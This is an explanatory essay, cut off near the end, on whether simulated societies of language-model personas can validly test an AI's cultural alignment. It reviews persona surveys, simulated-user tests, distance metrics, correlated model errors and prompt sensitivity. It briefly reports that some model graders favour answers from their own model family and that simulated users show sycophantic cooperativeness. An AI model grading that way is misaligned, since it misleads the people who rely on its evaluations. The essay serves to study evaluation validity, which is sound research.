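# When Simulated Societies of Language Agents Can Validly Test an AI's Cultural Alignment

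## Cultural alignment and the ways a simulated society can test it

Cultural alignment is how closely an AI's answers or conduct fit the values, norms and expectations of a cultural group. Finding out what members of the group think or want costs more than recording what an AI does, so researchers have begun to simulate the members. They tell a language model to speak as, say, a 60-year-old Buddhist woman from Osaka, then as several hundred other people, and treat the answers as if a population had given them.

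The result is a simulated society. Its members may answer questions separately, or they may talk, trade and vote together. Each member is based on a description called a persona, and the language model that generates the members' responses is called the simulator. The model under test is the AI whose cultural alignment the researchers want to judge. Sometimes the simulator is also the model under test.

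In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter target. They define a culturally aligned model as one whose responses are in line with the distribution of judgments within a community across many culturally sensitive situations. People within Nigeria or Japan disagree with each other, so a model has to reflect how their opinions are divided rather than give a single national view.

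### A family dispute in two countries

An eldest child has a job offer abroad. The parents are ageing and need regular support, the younger siblings can't manage alone, and the extended family says that duty requires the eldest to stay. The parents insist they will be fine. The eldest describes this to an AI assistant and asks what to do. Should the advice differ if one user adds "I am from Nigeria" and another adds "I am from Japan"?

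Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put this dilemma and nine others to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash early in 2026, for users from ten countries. Two other language models scored each piece of advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). When the prompt was in English and named the country, the advice averaged 3.78 for Nigeria and 3.50 for Japan. On the survey benchmark, Nigerians scored 1.94 and Japanese 4.07. The models therefore gave both countries similar advice, which was far more individualist than the Nigerian benchmark and somewhat more collectivist than the Japanese one.

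One suspected cause is post-training, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. Raters from individualist societies may reward advice about personal choice. Jeripity Venkata did not test this explanation.

The size of the gaps is also somewhat suspect. On several survey items the benchmark gives a country exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which Jeripity Venkata explains as a national average at the end of the answer scale. That would require every respondent to have given the same extreme answer. Jeripity Venkata also points out that the study measured how models behave, not what users in these countries want. Nigerian eldest children, for example, were not asked which advice they would find fitting.

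Asking people about their values directly is possible but expensive. The most common human reference in this research is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has reached over 450,000 respondents in 120 countries since 1981, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. Interviewers mostly visit people at home, and the sample must represent at least 95% of a country's population, according to WVS Indonesia. When the WVS and its European sister survey share fieldwork, the European Values Study's *EVS WVS cooperation agreement* (2023) requires at least 1,200 people for each survey's half of the national sample. The Policy Institute at King's received £1m for the next British round alone. National teams have to raise such money themselves. A year after the current wave began, the World Values Survey's call for new investigators (2025)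 listed Germany, Mexico and Singapore among the countries still looking for funds.

A developer who wants to check an assistant in dozens of countries, and again after each update, can't wait for that. The survey also has no question about what an AI should tell an eldest child. Simulating a few hundred respondents costs little, and the developer can ask them any question.

### Three test designs

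Researchers use simulated societies in three ways, and evidence for one often fails to carry over to another.

In a persona survey, a model answers a questionnaire as many different personas, and researchers score how closely its answers match those of the real group. Treating such answers as a sample of people is called silicon sampling. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B for 13 combinations of language and country. One prompt said that the user came from, for example, Egypt, another told the model to answer as an Egyptian, and a third asked it to predict how an Egyptian would answer. With no country named, GPT-5.4's answers lay about 0.34 from the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.336 when the prompt mentioned the user's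 country, 0.313 when the model played a person from that country, and 0.270 when it predicted that person's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well under all three wordings. GPT-5.4 evidently has knowledge of people from these countries that it uses less when playing one of them, and barely at all when answering one. A good score in a persona survey is therefore much stronger evidence of what a model can reproduce about a group than of how it treats users from that group.

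A persona survey must reproduce the spread of opinion, including minority opinions. Its designers must also decide whether to simulate people's own values or the values they think their community expects. Yao and colleagues asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about each separately. The two profiles were similar but not identical, and in nearly all the cultures the simulated members matched the perceived expectations more closely than the personal values.

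In a simulated-user test, the personas instead bring problems to the model under test, react to its replies, or grade them. In *CultureConverse*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built such a test for ten East and Southeast Asian regions. In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father wants space in a hotel for the tea ceremony at his child's wedding. Hidden notes list what could go wrong, such as burning incense indoors against the hotel's fire rules. The model under test sees only the chat and has to work out the constraints from what the father reveals turn by turn.

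GPT-5 mini played every user, graded every conversation, and came first among the 18 assistants tested, with 4.28 out of 5. Tan and colleagues recognised the risk of bias and compared its grades with those of 42 human annotators on 1,250 dialogues. Its grades were within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time, while pairs of humans were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. This agreement is fair, but it can't exclude a bias of a few tenths of a point, and only a few tenths separate the top three assistants, all from OpenAI, from the next one. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B ranked in the middle, which is evidence against a simple bias towards OpenAI's models. The comparison with human annotators also provides little evidence about whether a real father in Malaysia would ask these things, in this order, in these words. The validity of a simulated-user test depends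 on how well it reproduces what people bring to an assistant, how much they reveal, when they push back, and what they count as help.

In an interacting society, the personas see each other's answers and argue, bargain or vote, and the researchers compare the collective outcome with a real society. The idea comes from agent-based modelling, in which social patterns emerge as many simulated individuals follow rules. *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took a step in this direction by measuring how far apart the WVS answers were within groups of five agents, one each for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. Of 18 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the most varied group, scoring 36.12 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 44.07 for the real countries. The differences shrank when agents saw the others' answers before giving their own.

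Xu and colleagues' data can't show whether that shrinkage is an error, because the human figure comes from survey respondents who never met. If five real people from these countries interacted, their values might also converge. A simulated society whose agents interact needs plausible influence (who yields to whom, and over what) as well as plausible starting values, and it must be compared with a human group that went through a similar interaction.

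### Measuring closeness

Many studies report cultural alignment as a position on the cultural map, a chart that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised from WVS data. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains the chart's two axes. The axis from traditional to secular-rational values reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The axis from survival to self-expression values reflects how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives, which is close to the eldest child's problem.

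Ten survey items determine a country's place: happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, an index of post-materialist priorities, and an index of the qualities children should learn. Principal component analysis compresses the ten national averages into the two numbers that preserve most of the difference between countries. Researchers put the same items to a model and run its answers through the same calculation. The result is a single point, which can't show how opinion divides within a country.

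For that, researchers compare whole distributions of answers. One example is the question on national pride, as reproduced in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values*, which has four answers from "very proud" (1) to "not at all proud" (4). The invented figures below show how a real group and three simulations of it might answer.

| | Very | Quite | Not very | Not at all | Average | Total variation | Wasserstein |
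|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 1.75 | | |
| Simulation A | 30% | 50% | 15% | 5% | 1.95 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Simulation B | 30% | 30% | 15% | 25% | 2.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Simulation C | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 1.75 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Total variation distance is the share of people who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the simulation's share and the real group's share for each of the four answers. It is 0.20 for both A and B, because each puts a fifth of the group under the wrong answer. But A moves those people only one step, from "very" to "quite" proud, while B moves them to the opposite end of the scale. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far people move. Here it is the share of people moved times the number of steps, divided by 3, the longest possible move.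 A scores 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.07, and B scores 0.2 × 3/3, or 0.20. Wedgwood and colleagues therefore used Wasserstein distance for answers with a natural order and total variation distance for answers without one.

Simulation C includes none of the people who lack pride in the country, but its average is exactly right, so a researcher who compared only averages would find no error.

The choice of what to compare matters as much as the formula. Wedgwood and colleagues collected 21,008 responses, which is one for each combination of question, country, wording and model, so they measured the distance from a single answer to a whole population. In the example above, even the best single answer lies 0.25 from the real group. A perfectly informed model would therefore still show part of each gap they report, though the changes from one wording to another remain informative. To score alignment,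 Xu and colleagues reduced each country to its most common answer. By that standard, a persona who answers "quite proud" is off by one step out of a possible three, even though 30% of the real group gives the same answer.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what the researcher claims it measures. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) takes this distinction from psychological testing, where reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

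They put the ten map items to twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models, and changed the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative. Mistral-7B moved by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between actual countries. A position that unstable can't be evidence of anything cultural. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11 units, but this consistency did not make it resemble any public, since its position was so far towards the secular-rational end that it fell off the plotted map.

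The same holds for simulated societies. A simulator that turns every Nigerian persona into the same pious patriarch will pass any test of whether repeated runs agree, and only a comparison with real Nigerians can reveal the stereotype.

### The objection that surveys miss the point

Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) doubt that reproducing the survey in a simulation would show much about how an assistant should behave. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, they argue that a general questionnaire can't capture how people's values show up when they use a particular AI system, because the same nominal value leads to different conduct in different settings. They cite, for instance, research in which marginalised communities showed unexpected trust in medical AI.

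Yao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this view. Their participants filled in a standard values questionnaire and later ranked the values that mattered to them in concrete situations. The questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values a person would rank higher about 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Context explains some of this inconsistency, because participants ranked conformity above self-direction in matters of law and social justice but far below it in choices about their own lives. The true figure may be somewhat higher than 53%, since a language model had to translate the situational values into the questionnaire's categories and probably added noise.

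In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), however, 65 Vietnamese respondents answered WVS questions directly and then chose between two options in scenarios written to match. Their answers and choices showed a statistically significant correspondence on six of ten topics under at least one test. So survey answers do carry over to some extent, at least when the situation is designed around the survey question, which users' own problems are not.

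Bravansky and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they told GPT-4o to answer 72 two-option questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. They asked for a bare choice, for reasoning followed by a choice, or for open writing such as an editorial or a reply to a radio host. Similarity to the real answers for China was 0.60 with a bare choice, 0.68 with reasoning and 0.65 in open writing. The other countries followed the same pattern, but the differences are modest and the confidence intervals overlap. The formats differed more in how often they produced no classifiable answer, which happened 29% to 40% of the time in open writing and less than 2% of the time with a bare choice. A similarity score based only on the classifiable answers in open writing therefore reflects a rather selective sample of what the model wrote.

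From this they conclude that cultural alignment should be a two-way ("bidirectional") process. Developers would ask people which values matter for a specific system, and users would shape how the system interacts with them to meet those values. The experiment supports only part of that, as it involved one model, one task and no human participants. But the proposal fits the eldest child's case well. A developer needs to know what Nigerians want from an AI that gives family advice, including whether it should first ask about the siblings, and a national average on respect for authority doesn't measure that.

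If Bravansky and colleagues are right, persona surveys use the wrong standard, however well they match the WVS. Simulated-user tests come closer to measuring the right thing, but developers would have to compare them with data from real people using the assistant, whom they had hoped not to have to recruit.

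## Arguments for and against letting model agents stand in for people

Model agents may be able to stand in for real respondents because of what language models learn in training. *Simulating Subjects* (Kozlowski and Evans, 2025) argues that models exposed to huge amounts of online text learn to reproduce the perspectives and speech of many social and cultural groups. On this view, a model has learned the answer patterns of devout farmers, secular students and many others, and a persona selects which pattern it produces. A model that gives individualist advice by default might then still accurately imitate a Nigerian parent talking about duty. Wedgwood and colleagues' results give this view some support, because GPT-5.4 came closer to a country's real answers when it predicted them than when it answered without a persona.

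Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a broader case in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. Kozlowski and Evans are among the co-authors, so the two works aren't independent. Some of their best evidence comes from 70 survey experiments with representative American samples, in which GPT-4 predicted how much each treatment would change people's responses. On a correlation adjusted for measurement error, GPT-4 scored 91%, laypeople 84%, GPT-3.5 82%, and two versions of GPT-3 25% and −9%. Anthis and colleagues expect further gains as models improve. They also point out that nobody reported how GPT-4 did on the effects that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful. American experiments are also weak evidence about cultures that appear less often in training text.

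Both works list serious limits. Kozlowski and Evans name bias, uniformity, atemporality, disembodiment, linguistic cultures and alien intelligence. Anthis and colleagues name five challenges: too little diversity, bias in portraying particular groups, sycophancy (answers that please the user too much), alienness and poor generalisation to new settings. Alienness means that a model can match people on the surface while working differently underneath. In personality tests, for example, models reproduce broad human patterns, but the correlations between their traits are much larger than in people.

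Neither work proposes to do without people. Kozlowski and Evans call validation against human data essential. Anthis and colleagues recommend current simulations only for pilot and exploratory studies, where mistakes do less harm because human participants come later. But a cultural alignment test often serves as the final study, as when a developer releases an assistant in Kenya because it scored well in simulation.

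### The average persona

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that training itself reduces the variety of a language model's answers. A model learns by raising the probability of the text in its training data, which they say rewards common expressions and suppresses rare ones. The result, in their view, is an "average persona" that gives the population's typical answer no matter whom the model is supposed to be playing.

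Training a model to predict text rewards it for matching the split between a group's answers, at least when the model can tell which group is writing. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 70% of a group would write "yes" to some question and 30% would write "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has an average penalty of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61. If it gives "yes" a probability of 99%, the average penalty rises to 1.39.

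In pretraining, a model often can't tell which group a writer belongs to, so its best prediction is a blend of several groups. Post-training may narrow the answers further, because it rewards the ones raters like best. Anthis and colleagues blame both stages. If post-training were the main cause, models that haven't gone through it should simulate people better, but the comparisons they cite gave mixed results.

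The lack of variety among model agents is better established than its cause. In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people did (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often. Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their results with human data. All fourteen checked the average, but only nine checked the variety, and seven of those found less of it than among people. The only study in the review classed as being about culture had no human comparison. Wu and colleagues note that Argyle and colleagues' influential criteria for "algorithmic fidelity" didn't explicitly require the variety to match that of people.

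When a simulation gets the average right but shows too little variety, Wu and colleagues would accept qualitative claims about the group as a whole but would be wary of claims about proportions and individuals. This is a problem for persona surveys, because a score such as total variation distance compares only proportions.

### From surveyed groups to unsurveyed ones

A researcher who finds that simulated Germans and Mexicans match the World Values Survey (WVS) may then want to simulate a group that nobody has surveyed. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "validate-then-simulate" and attributes it to Kozlowski and Evans. They suggest that success in one context might justify simulating hard-to-reach populations or the attitudes of people in the past.

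Hullman and colleagues object that a model that matches people well where human data exist may still be systematically wrong where they don't. They cite a study of 156 experiments in psychology and management, in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. A researcher who checked only the effects that were significant among people would have missed this.

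Extrapolating from surveyed groups to unsurveyed ones is probably riskier for cultures, since groups that survey teams haven't reached may also have left less text online. Anthis and colleagues report that accuracy in the studies they reviewed was substantially lower for particular groups than for whole populations.

Even in a well-surveyed country, a persona often has little more than a nationality to represent its culture. For example, *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) includes a prompt template that tells the model its attitudes reflect the "dominant cultural norms, historical experiences, and collective values" of its country. A model that follows this instruction will tend to leave out people who dissent from those norms. Other templates tell the model to prefer moderate answers when uncertain, or to be decisive. These instructions can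 change the spread of answers for reasons unrelated to the country.

A persona based only on nationality can misrepresent minorities, such as the Malaysian Chinese father in Tan and colleagues' hotel conversation. A persona built from Malaysia's dominant norms would mostly describe the Malay majority, and would be a poor guide to what he wants from his child's tea ceremony.

### When the model under test also plays the people

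If the simulator is also the model under test, an error in the simulated people can hide the same error in the AI. The following illustration and its numbers are invented.

Let *h* be the real group's mean answer on a scale from 1 to 10, and *d* the answer that the model under test gives by default. Suppose that playing a persona moves the model only part of the way from *d* to *h*. The simulated group's mean is then

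*s* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wd*

where *w* is the pull of the default. At *w* = 0 the simulated mean is exactly right, and at *w* = 1 the personas answer, on average, just as the model does without them. The researcher wants to know *d* − *h* but measures

*d* − *s* = *d* − (1 − *w*)*h* − *wd* = (1 − *w*)(*d* − *h*).

With *h* = 3, *d* = 8 and *w* = 0.5, the simulated mean is 5.5. The measured gap is then 2.5 when the true gap is 5, so the simulation understates the model's misalignment by half.

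The error can also change which AI appears better aligned. Suppose a rival AI answers 4, so its true gap is only 1, and the researcher judges it against the same simulated group.

| Pull of the default (*w*) | Simulated mean | Measured gap, AI that answers 8 | Measured gap, AI that answers 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

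The two AIs tie when the simulated mean, *s* = 3 + 5*w*, reaches 6, halfway between their answers. This happens at *w* = 0.6. Above that value, the test ranks the worse-fitting AI first.

When *w* is negative, the personas are caricatures that exaggerate how the real group differs from the model's default. At *w* = −0.4, the true gap of 5 appears as 7, which makes the AI seem worse than it is. But the error can also hide a real gap. An AI that caricatured the group in the same way and answered 1 would get a perfect score, although its true gap is 2, while the AI that answers 4 would be marked 3 points off.

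The researcher also cannot find *w* from the simulation. If the default is 8 and the simulated mean is 5.5, the real mean could be 5.5 (if *w* = 0), 3 (if *w* = 0.5) or 6.75 (if *w* = −1). The researcher needs data from real members of the group to determine which is correct.

In practice *w* will also differ between questions and cultures. Suppose a second culture has a real mean of 5 and the model simulates it perfectly. The measured gap is then 3, compared with 2.5 for the first culture, so the developer would work on the second culture even though the model fits the first one worse.

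There is some evidence that simulated users behave more positively than real ones. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an "assistant bias": models that play users tend to cooperate and pursue the task, and they rarely show the frustration or disengagement of real users. According to earlier work the paper cites, prompting a model to play a role doesn't override this tendency. Jeong and colleagues identified the bias in a model's internal activity by comparing how it represented the same dialogue from the user's side and from the assistant's. An assistant therefore has an easier time with these simulated users than it would with real ones.

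### Using a different simulator, or several

The obvious reply is to have another company's model play the people. This replaces *d* in the formula for *s* with the other model's default, which helps only if the two defaults differ. It also makes the test favour AIs that resemble the new simulator. If the simulator's default is 4 and *w* is still 0.5, the simulated mean is 3.5, so the AI that answers 4 has a measured gap of 0.5 rather than 1.

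Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. This weakens the hope that better models will solve the problem, though the study used questions with correct answers, not questions about cultural values.

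Language models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 predictions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

Changing the model helps more with favouritism in grading. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models tended to give higher scores to answers from their own families, while Llama and Mistral models did not. But even an impartial grader can't correct for simulated users who don't resemble any real person.

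A researcher using several simulators could treat disagreement among them as a warning of error. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this with six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large, Mistral Small, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Next 80B), which answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. The six models had 58% of the variance in their errors in common. Disagreement can't reveal this shared error because it shifts every model's answer by the same amount.

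Disagreement was a better warning of invalid estimates for differences between two countries than for a single country's answers. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was more than ten percentage points off. For a single country's answers, an invalid estimate showed more disagreement than a valid one 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For differences between two countries, the figure was 87%. This seems to be because about two-thirds of the common error was the same in every country, so subtracting one country's estimate from another's removes it.

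This should make simulations better at comparing cultures than at measuring where each one stands, but the advantage carries over to an alignment test only if the AI lies on the same side of both groups. Otherwise the shared error doesn't cancel. In Jeripity Venkata's study, the advice to Nigerians was 1.84 points more individualist than their benchmark, and the advice to Japanese users was 0.57 points less individualist than theirs. If a simulation had placed both populations 0.5 points too individualist, the Nigerian gap would shrink to 1.34 and the Japanese gap would grow to 1.07, so the models would seem to serve the two countries almost equally badly.

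The warning also misses many errors. Of the differences Zerhoudi could judge, 63.7% were invalid. After he set aside for human assessment the fifth with the most disagreement, 54.8% of the rest were still invalid. Human data helped more directly. When Zerhoudi estimated each question's shared error from seven countries and subtracted it from the results for the other five, the average error for single countries fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. This correction requires people's answers to the same questions from some countries, but not all.

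### Richer personas

Anthis and colleagues recommend giving the model much more information about each person. Their main example is a project in which researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and put the transcripts into the prompts. The resulting agents predicted participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later, and the differences in accuracy between demographic groups shrank. The result is impressive, but it required more than a thousand long interviews, and a developer who can afford those in Kenya could also ask the interviewees about the assistant.

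Personas made from a list of characteristics are cheaper but seem to work much less well. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), Korean personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real respondents matched in the same way. The personas also got the effect of age wrong. On one environmental question, personas aged 60 and over were the age group least likely to choose a particular option (32%), while real people of that age chose it slightly more often (53%) than real people aged 19 to 29 (49%).

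*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. Synthetic respondents closely reproduced the part of human answers that the persona's characteristics explain, especially personal values, but matched the individuals behind them only weakly. This matters even though a cultural alignment test doesn't need to match individuals, because people with the same profile disagree for reasons the profile leaves out. If every persona gives the answer its profile predicts, that disagreement disappears from the simulated group.

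Researchers can try to make simulated people more varied. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gives each persona its own priorities among six values, such as tradition and self-direction, and lets it deviate from its party's line. But the method's last step shifts the simulated answers to each question until their overall distribution matches that of human answers. Because the proportions come from human data, the simulation can't supply them for a question that people haven't been asked.

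### Training on simulated cultures

Developers can also use simulated people to train an AI, which creates a new way for the same error to enter both the AI and its test. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025), Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych had Llama 3.1 70B play both sides of conversations set in China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom. They gave the speakers local names and private goals, and adapted the settings, for instance by moving a scene from a bar in London to a teahouse in Suzhou. The prompts drew on the cultural map and on Geert Hofstede's dimensions, another scheme for describing national cultures. The researchers filtered the conversations with GPT-4 and then trained seven smaller models on them.

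To test the result, Liu and colleagues had each model answer 44 World Values Survey questions as 1,000 personas per country. They compared the distribution of these answers with that of the real ones using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 0.601 to 0.511, and its match with individual respondents rose from 32% to 40%. Five other models improved by less, and Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse.

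In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, training Llama 3.1 8B on conversations about mathematics brought its divergence down only to 0.582, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. The choice of teacher also mattered, since conversations from Qwen2.5 32B instead of Llama 3.1 70B gave 0.562. Still, the cultural map is built from WVS answers, so some information from the survey may have reached the models through the prompts before the test. The test was also a persona survey, so it is weak evidence of how the models treat users from these countries.

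This study avoids circularity because real people gave the answers at the end. Suppose a developer had used simulated answers there too. In the earlier illustration, the real mean was 3, the model's default 8 and the simulated mean 5.5. Training the model to answer 5.5 would still help, since the true gap would fall from 5 to 2.5. But a test against the same simulated group would show a gap of zero, so the developer would have no reason to continue training.

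## How reliably surveys measure an AI's own cultural position

The earlier illustration treated the two AIs' answers, 8 and 4, as known. In practice a researcher has to measure them, usually by giving each AI a questionnaire written for people. If the result depends on the order of the options or the tone of the prompt, the gap between an AI and a group is uncertain even when the data about the group are perfect.

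### Placing a model on the cultural map

Much of this research follows the approach of *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). The final version, from 2024, covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Tao and colleagues gave each model the ten cultural-map items with the instruction "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". For every model except GPT-3, they repeated this with nine rewordings, such as "typical person" or "world citizen", and averaged the results.

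In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) calculate a model's position on the map from its ten answers. They subtract the human average from each answer and divide by the human standard deviation. They then apply the weights from the map's principal component analysis, sum the results for each axis, and rescale the sums to the map's units.

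All five OpenAI models were close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the cultural map. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five leaned towards self-expression values, but on the traditional-secular axis GPT-4o was fairly secular, GPT-4-turbo more traditional, and GPT-4 close to the global average.

However, a country's position averages many people's answers, while a model asked once gives only one. If 60% of a country's people say that most people can be trusted, the country's average lies between the two options, but the model must pick one of them. When a new wording flips the model's answer, its position moves as far as a country's would if its people went from all giving one answer to all giving the other. Averaging over ten wordings makes these shifts smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

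Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance to the 107 countries and territories from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so GPT-4o couldn't reproduce Finnish answers when asked to, even though its default answers happened to resemble them.

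### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys of AI models' cultural alignment. Stability means a model's cultural alignment stays the same when the test's format changes but its meaning doesn't. Extrapolability means alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts alignment on others. Steerability means a prompt can reliably make a model take a particular culture's perspective. The paper tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

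One test of stability used 180 questions from a collection of international surveys, reversing the order of the answer options and asking for either the option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries, so a trivial change of format could shift answers as much as a real cultural difference would.

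Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that a model reveals without being asked about values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models judged 600 pairs. The researchers varied the rating scale, the role the model played, whether it rated the letters together or separately, and whether it had to give reasons. Asking for reasons had an effect of 0.770 on the preference for long-term over short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on the preference concerning power distance (acceptance of hierarchy).

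The evidence from changing roles is weaker. Khan and colleagues thought that switching the role between hiring manager, career coach and job applicant shouldn't alter the verdict. But their prompt described the hiring manager's organisation as "focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to prefer a forward-looking letter. The role also had its largest effect on long-term orientation.

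To test extrapolability, they had the models answer Hofstede's 24-question survey as people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then by their scores on every smaller set of dimensions, and measured how well the groupings agreed. Agreement was close to chance with only one or two dimensions and exceeded 0.8 with most of them, where 1 is a perfect match. However, a grouping based on five of the six dimensions is bound to resemble one based on all six.

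Real survey data showed the same pattern, so it largely reflects Hofstede's dimensions rather than a defect in language models. A model that matches Japan on individualism may still be far from it on hierarchy, so researchers have to measure both.

To test steerability, Khan and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical person from each of 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions, the ratio was still 1.94. By this measure, people from another country would approximate a country's answers better than a model asked to answer as a typical person from that country.

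The 6.14 figure is hard to reconcile with the spread between countries. If countries typically differ by a little over 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, six times that is about 0.7, which would put the models near the opposite end of the scale from real people on most questions. The 1.94 figure is more believable, though part of it may come from comparing a model's whole-number answers with national averages, which usually fall between the options.

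In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Hofstede's survey to ten models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and asked them to answer as average people from 20 countries, in 20 languages. The answers for different countries were too similar, converging on a moderate "global average" near the middle of almost every dimension.

This makes a raw score misleading. India had the smallest error, but mainly because the real India is close to the global average. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore proposed a deviation ratio:

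deviation ratio = (country's distance from the global average) / (model's distance from the country)

The numerator is the error from guessing the global average for that country, so a ratio below 1 means that the model did worse than this guess. The United States scored 1.99 and Germany 1.13, but 15 of the 20 countries scored below 1, with Bangladesh lowest at 0.59. This interpretation follows the study's formula, but the study's text describes the numerator as the model's own distance from the average, which would change what a ratio below 1 means.

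Hofstede's scoring may produce some of the convergence. Each dimension is a weighted sum of differences between pairs of answers, plus a constant. If a model rates every item "very important", the differences are all zero and every country gets the same score. Sukiennik and colleagues didn't test how much this contributed.

### How a missing option changes the conclusion

Khan and colleagues' case study shows how one design choice can produce a striking result. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. In their test, the model had to choose between saving people from one country or another.

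Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o every pairing of the same 11 countries, in both orders. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, its answers favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option every time, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

GPT-4o may still have a preference, since people who tick "no preference" may also lean one way when forced to choose. The studies also used different measures. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had estimated exchange rates between lives. But a researcher who ran only one version of the question could report a ranking of nationalities or perfect equality, depending on the version. The cultural map contains both kinds of question. Its item on respect for authority allows "don't mind", while its item on trust forces a choice. Khan and colleagues recommend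 that researchers register their design in advance and have others try to overturn the result.

### Comparing noise with signal

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to put a number on the problem. They asked each of their twelve models the ten map items with 30 prompts, made from ten wordings in three tones, and also repeated one prompt ten times with different random seeds. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

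NSR = (*a* + *b*) / *c*

Here *a* is the standard deviation of the model's answers across seeds, *b* is the standard deviation across prompts, and *c*, the "cultural signal", is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, the noise exceeds the signal.

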